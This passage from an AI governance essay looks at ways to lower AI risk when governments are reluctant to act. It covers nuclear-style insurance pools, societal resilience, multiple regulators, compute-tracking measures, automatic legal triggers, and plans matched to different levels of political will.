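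Insurers can make companies safer because they pay for accidents and can demand precautions as a condition of coverage. But they are wary of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG and two other insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. After 11 September 2001, many insurers likewise stopped covering terrorism, and the market recovered only after Congress promised in 2002 to share large losses.

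Nuclear power has the most relevant insurance arrangement. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor owners to carry private insurance. Since 1975 it has also made all of them contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. The total available is about $16 billion, and the owners' liability ends there. A similar pool would give each AI developer a financial reason to care about the others' safety, but developers are unlikely to create one unless a law requires it. A cap as low as the nuclear one would leave most of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster uncompensated.

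### Societal resilience

Resilience means limiting the damage that an AI system can do, whoever built it and whatever they promised. A city can keep its water pumps operable by hand, and a laboratory that sells synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative and its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will adapt more slowly, which will set the pace of AI's effects.

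*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that limiting powerful AI to a few companies can make society more fragile by creating single points of failure. A resilient society would depend less on any one company or agency making the right decision. If society has time to strengthen its defences, they will be useful even if forecasts about particular models are wrong.

The 2017 WannaCry attack exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had published a fix about two months earlier, and computers that had installed the fix were protected. This defence worked without any government having to identify or stop the attacker. But many British hospitals had not installed the fix, and because they belonged to a public health service, their resilience depended in practice on the state. Vaccine stockpiles and much of the power and water supply also depend on the state. Private companies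 can help, for example by giving defenders earlier access than attackers to a model that finds software flaws.

The approach is weakest if a model can adapt to each defence, or if AI progresses much faster than institutions can respond. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. Someone who expects it to happen within two years will want to limit the models as well. Kapoor and colleagues also call for institutional reform, so their approach needs a government that can improve, though it relies less on officials making a correct decision in an emergency.

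### Relying on several jurisdictions

A developer that sells worldwide may find it cheaper to follow one strict set of procedures than to run several. When that happens, one working regulator can protect people in countries that have none. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act in a single document, which is some evidence that the two laws can shape the same internal process even while the United States has no comparable federal law.

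Companies can also avoid a strict jurisdiction. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the European Union an upcoming model that handled images as well as text, because the rules there were unpredictable. That protected Europeans from any fault in the model but did not make it safer elsewhere. OpenAI's framework applies to models it has released externally, but only in some cases to those it uses internally.

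The regulators also need to be independent of one another to serve as backups. American trade pressure could weaken European enforcement, and a federal law overriding state rules could end enforcement in California. Australia's planned regulator would help more if it could act on its own evidence than if it waited for the EU to act.

### Keeping the option to act later

Other proposals involve small steps that an unwilling government might take now so that a willing one can do more later. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but build the capacity to regulate competently. They think markets handle national security risks badly, but that strict early rules might push development abroad or target the wrong danger. Capacity takes years to build, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will not have it in time.

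Winter and Bullock's list includes reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, secure channels between allied governments, definitions that officials can update quickly, and staff who can test models. They expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but burden developers only negligibly. The light burden makes the measures easier to pass than a shutdown power, and people who disagree about the danger can support them for different reasons.

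The main difficulty is that government capacity can decay while it goes unused, as it has at the US testing unit. Winter and Bullock also assume that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh the risks. People who doubt this have little reason to accept light regulation now, especially if it might not be possible to restrict AI later.

Barnett imagines governments banning training runs above a compute limit, moving large stocks of AI chips into monitored data centres and checking one another's compliance. He identifies 15 developments, in four groups, that could make these measures much harder or impossible, and rates how easily a government could reverse each one.

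| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of hardware | Chip monitoring that developers or states can evade | Untracked existing chips; untracked new production | |
| Compute limits that stop working | | Training spread over many small sites; failed restrictions on research | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI |
| Catastrophically dangerous models | | | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run without people |
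| Loss of political feasibility | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | |

The dangerous models get the worst ratings because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The best freely downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. To control such a model, a government would have to monitor even small groups of chips.

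Barnett also cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 41 after five years at the lower rate, or about three after two years at the higher rate, and no agency could find every group of chips that small.

Three of the five political obstacles are reversible, but none of the dangerous models are. A later government could therefore overcome today's lack of will and still find that it had nothing left to restrain. Barnett recommends five steps to prevent this:

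- tracking AI chips, partly through location devices built into new ones
- keeping the manufacture of chips concentrated in a few places
- developing ways to monitor what chips are doing
- requiring developers to report their models' abilities and any incidents
- starting talks with rival states about verification

Each of these steps needs a government to act. Barnett considers their drawbacks relatively small, but some would remain even if AI turned out to be safe. For example, he suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips, which would make universities and new companies more dependent on large cloud providers. He also concedes that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, which is a reason to act early but makes it hard to tell a reluctant minister when action is needed.

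### Rules that take effect unless someone stops them

Legislators can also write laws so that restrictions take effect if a regulator fails to act. In 1984 Congress did not trust the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate hazardous waste, so it set deadlines for new treatment standards. If the agency missed one, a ban on burying the waste in the ground would take effect. Companies that needed to dispose of waste then had a reason to want the standards finished, and the agency largely met its deadlines.

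An AI law could work the same way. It might give the Commerce Department 18 months to write testing standards for frontier models and, if the department missed the deadline, forbid the release of more capable models until the standards were finished. A commerce secretary who disliked regulation could no longer block it by doing nothing, and developers would lobby the department to finish the standards.

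Once passed, the automatic rule would also be hard to repeal. An AI law usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it. After the rule becomes law, its opponents would be the ones who need 60 votes. But supporters must first get it passed, which is easiest when the restriction is still years away.

Automatic rules fail if they hurt a well-organised group that Congress wants to please. A 1997 law required Medicare to cut its payments to doctors whenever spending grew beyond a target. After the first cut, in 2002, Congress postponed or cancelled later cuts 17 times, and in 2015 it repealed the formula. AI developers have at least as much influence as doctors, so automatic rules that hurt them could fail in the same way.

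Officials can also ignore a rule that has taken effect. Under a 2015 United Nations resolution, earlier sanctions on Iran would return 30 days after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later, but Russia and China called the process invalid and refused to recognise it. An American president could similarly tell the Commerce Department not to enforce an automatic limit on AI models.

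### Planning for different levels of political will

Nobody knows how willing governments will be to act when a warning arrives, so a plan that suits only one level of political will is risky. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research set out four plans for reducing the risk that AI systems take control. Plan A assumes governments will agree to slow down together. Plan B assumes a committed US government, and Plan C relies mainly on a leading company using its head start for safety. Plan D is for a small group of worried employees at a company that mostly doesn't share their concern.

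The measures in this section require different levels of political will. Monitored data centres and a long pause need something close to Plan A, while safety cases and halt systems could work under Plan C. Under Plan D, employees could still build better monitoring if it uses few enough resources for their managers to tolerate.

The AI Futures Project has also called its road map Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a wish list that assumes America has some extra foresight and determination. Such a plan is useful if political will appears, because officials won't have time to invent one, but it offers little guidance otherwise.

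*We need breadth first AI safety plans* makes a related criticism of Google's April 2025 safety plan, which it considers the best from any frontier developer. The essay lists eight conditions that must all hold for the plan to work, so the plan is fragile even if each condition is likely. Planning for several situations makes a plan less fragile.

The chance that governments will cooperate also affects which research looks most valuable. Suppose, with invented figures, that one safety method requires a year's pause and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, but works only if governments cooperate, and the chance of that is 15 percent. Another method requires almost nothing and lowers the risk by 5 points whether or not they cooperate. The expected reduction is 3 points for the first method and 5 for the second, so the second is the better choice, even though it would lower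 the risk less if governments cooperated. If the chance of cooperation rose above 25 percent, the first method would be better.

### Whether preparing for weak government weakens it

Critics can object that these preparations give governments an excuse to do nothing, because politicians can point to an industry inspectorate or a voluntary pause and say the problem is under control. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* acknowledges that technical safety plans requiring little sacrifice pose a similar danger, because they might encourage people to call for developing AI as fast as possible.

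*Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) provides evidence for this worry from six experiments. People were less likely to support a carbon tax if they could also support a much weaker measure, which enrolled households in green electricity plans unless they opted out. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the weaker measure would achieve. People had apparently hoped to solve the problem without paying much.

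In the US nuclear industry, for example, a 1982 law required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to issue regulations or guidance on training plant workers. In 1985 the NRC chose to rely on the training programme of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, and issued a policy statement without binding requirements. A federal court ruled in 1990 that this did not satisfy the law, and the NRC adopted a mandatory rule in 1993. Relying on a good private programme had delayed a binding rule by about eight years, but the NRC could then write the rule around training that plants had already tested.

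Private measures have helped AI legislation in the same way, since developers' own safety policies informed the laws in California, New York and the EU. Refusing to prepare would make sense only if the lack of alternatives made governments noticeably more likely to act, and Washington's response to the 2026 incidents gives little reason to expect that.

The risk that these measures give governments an excuse not to act is serious enough to affect how people design and describe them. A developer that announces a pause can say which dangers the pause doesn't address, as the carbon tax experiments suggest. An evaluator can send its findings to a public agency as well as to the company, so that officials can't later claim they didn't know. A legislature that relies on a private scheme can set a date on which binding rules will replace the scheme unless it has met published targets.
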